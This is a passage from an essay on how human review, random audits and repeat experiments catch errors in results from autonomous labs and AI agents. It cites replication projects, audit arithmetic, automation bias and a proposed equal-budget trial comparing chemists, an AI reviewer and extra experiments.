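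Litvak's results seem more encouraging about using several AI systems, because combining them raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. The two findings may be compatible, since models limited to five comments may all make the same obvious ones but differ more when they make fifty.

Kim and colleagues could rate only the criticisms that reviewers had made, so their figures leave out any error that every reviewer missed.

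### What gets past review

Repeating published experiments can reveal problems that reviewers missed. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because information was missing. Reviewers had approved all 53 papers, but the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly available for only four of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

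*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original paper found a positive effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the repeats should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but only 43% did. The paper counted 46% of all replications, of both positive and null results, as successful based on several criteria. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated dozens of biomedical experiments from Brazilian laboratories, reported in 2025 that fewer than half held up by any of its criteria.

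A failed replication does not prove that the first result was false. The second team may have made a mistake, or the effect may occur only under narrower conditions than the original paper stated. A successful replication does not prove that the explanation was right, since both experiments may share a fault, as those of the two groups that used the amine reaction did.

Still, bad luck in the repeats is an unlikely explanation for the shrinking effects. Scientists and journals prefer striking results, so published effects are likely to be exaggerated, for the same reason that the top score among a thousand enzymes is. A reviewer can't detect this by reading the paper, because a large effect produced by luck looks the same as a real one. This is the best evidence on the subject for preferring more experiments to more reading. But the repeats were independent of the original laboratories, and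 other scientists had reviewed the protocols before the work began, so the results don't show that a laboratory can expose its own errors by running more of its own experiments.

The journal's reviewers passed the A-Lab paper, but outside chemists found its faults within months. Szymanski and colleagues corrected the paper more than two years after publication. In the meantime, anyone who built a database or trained a model on the original claims could have copied the errors.

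The outside critics were specialists in the point at issue, and the paper's fame gave them a reason to spend time on it. Few papers get that much attention. So the case shows what good reviewers can do, but it is weak evidence of the scrutiny a typical result from an autonomous laboratory would receive.

### Too many results to read

A person who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 36,000 reactions in the six-month GPT-5 project would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

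Papers that AI produces cheaply don't necessarily need less checking. In a trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each manuscript. The AI Scientist, an AI system, can produce a paper in 15 hours for around $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Its papers had problems such as invented references and duplicated figures. A workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions accepted one of the system's three papers.

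Random audits cost much less than reading everything. If a share *p* of the results is wrong and an auditor picks *n* at random, then

chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% are wrong, 299 samples give a 95% chance. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work instead of 3,000.

But an auditor may see an error without recognising it. If the auditor notices only 30% of errors, about the rate in the BMJ trial, *p* becomes 0.3 × *p*, and the audit needs 998 samples and 83 hours for the same chance of catching one. Even a perfect auditor who finds nothing wrong in 299 samples can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 360 bad reactions.

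How the auditor chooses samples also matters, because errors often come in groups. The GPT-5 project had two badly designed plates among 480. An auditor who drew 299 recipes from all the plates would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one from a bad plate. Reading four whole plates instead, which is about the same amount of work, would have given less than a 2% chance.

An audit can easily miss the most important result. A random sample of 299 reactions out of 36,000 has a 0.8% chance of including the record-breaking one. A laboratory should therefore check its best results as well as a random sample of the rest. An audit of the records also won't reveal an instrument that gives the same error on every sample. And a sample of completed experiments can't include a control that the laboratory forgot to run, so somebody has to review the plan as well.

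Faster science may add to the pressure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

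The backlog of untested hypotheses is a good reason to build more autonomous laboratories but a weaker reason to remove reviewers, because testing them all would produce many more results for people or machines to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

### Do people check less when the machine is usually right?

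Human review may also get worse as AI agents improve. A chemist who has checked 200 of an agent's conclusions and found no mistakes has less reason to read the next one carefully. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too readily automation bias.

Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions, which shows that AI errors can mislead human reviewers. That result doesn't show whether the radiologists would have checked more carefully if the system had been wrong more often, and surveys and usage records can't settle this either. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures show that many scientists check AI output, but they don't measure how well.

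Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from scientists to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists followed up on the output, for example by asking for a correction or an explanation. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which suggests they don't accept all output equally readily. But the count leaves out checks made outside the chat, and a scientist may ask for a revision without having looked for errors.

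Final results can improve even when reviewers rely too much on an agent, if the agent makes few enough errors. Suppose one laboratory's agent gets 100 of 1,000 conclusions wrong and its reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 50. A second laboratory's better agent gets only 40 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only four, leaving 36. The second laboratory is more accurate, although its reviewers contribute little. The main danger is that it still counts on them to catch a rare, serious error that they have stopped looking for.

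An experiment could test whether reviewers become less careful when an agent is rarely wrong. Two groups of chemists would each review 100 of an agent's conclusions. In the first 90, the agent would be wrong twice for one group and 20 times for the other. The last ten would be the same for both groups, and five of them would contain planted errors. If the group with the more reliable agent missed more of those five, its reviewers had become less careful. Laboratories could also plant a few known errors in their ordinary review queues, which would keep reviewers alert and show how often they miss errors.

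### Which of the five jobs people do well

Routine checking of designs and inferences looks like a poor use of people's time, because journal reviewers miss most planted errors and AI systems now find a large share of those planted in separate tests. People may still be needed to look for what is missing, since AI reviewers are weak at that. But nobody tested human reviewers on Litvak's omissions, so people might have missed them too.

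The evidence on how well people check whether a measurement is valid consists mainly of individual cases. Specialists did this very well when they re-examined the A-Lab's patterns and when they traced the bad stocks at Ginkgo. We hear about such cases because somebody succeeded, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. They do suggest that people are most useful when they have relevant expertise, raw data and a specific reason for suspicion.

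People are not very consistent judges of importance. In Kim and colleagues' study, when two scientists rated whether the same criticism was significant, marginal or insignificant, they agreed 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. This disagreement is a reason not to treat one reviewer's opinion as the standard that an AI system must match, though it doesn't show that either committee was wrong, because there are no agreed correct answers about importance. Novelty is easier to score, but the A-Lab's reviewers still missed that chemists had already reported some of the compounds.

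None of these studies measures how well people decide whether to run an experiment. The case for keeping people in charge of that decision rests on their authority and responsibility, not on a record of accuracy.

### A trial with equal budgets

The most useful comparison would be of how many errors human review and automated experiments catch for the same amount of money. Two hours of a chemist's time at $100 an hour costs about as much as five of Ginkgo's cheapest runs, at $39 each. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

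A robotic laboratory could prepare 200 complete records, with the plan, the raw data and the agent's conclusion. Half would be sound. The other half would each contain one planted fault, such as a missing control, two swapped samples, a conclusion that goes beyond the data, or a "new" compound from an old paper. The laboratory would keep the physical samples so that anyone could measure them again. Four groups would then look for the faults with $200 per record:

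- chemists who specialise in the subject
- an AI reviewer that can run code and search the literature
- chemists working with the AI reviewer
- an agent that can spend the money only on further experiments, with no reviewer

For each kind of fault, the researchers would record how many faults each group caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. A hundred faults would usually be enough to distinguish a group that catches 30% from one that catches 50%, but not to compare the groups closely on any single kind of fault.

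If the fourth group caught the swapped samples and missing controls at least as often as the chemists did, experiments could take over those parts of review. The fourth group should do badly on the old compounds, but if the AI reviewer caught those, the laboratory would need a literature search for them rather than a person. If the chemists caught faults that neither the AI reviewer nor the extra experiments exposed, the laboratory would know where to direct its limited human attention.
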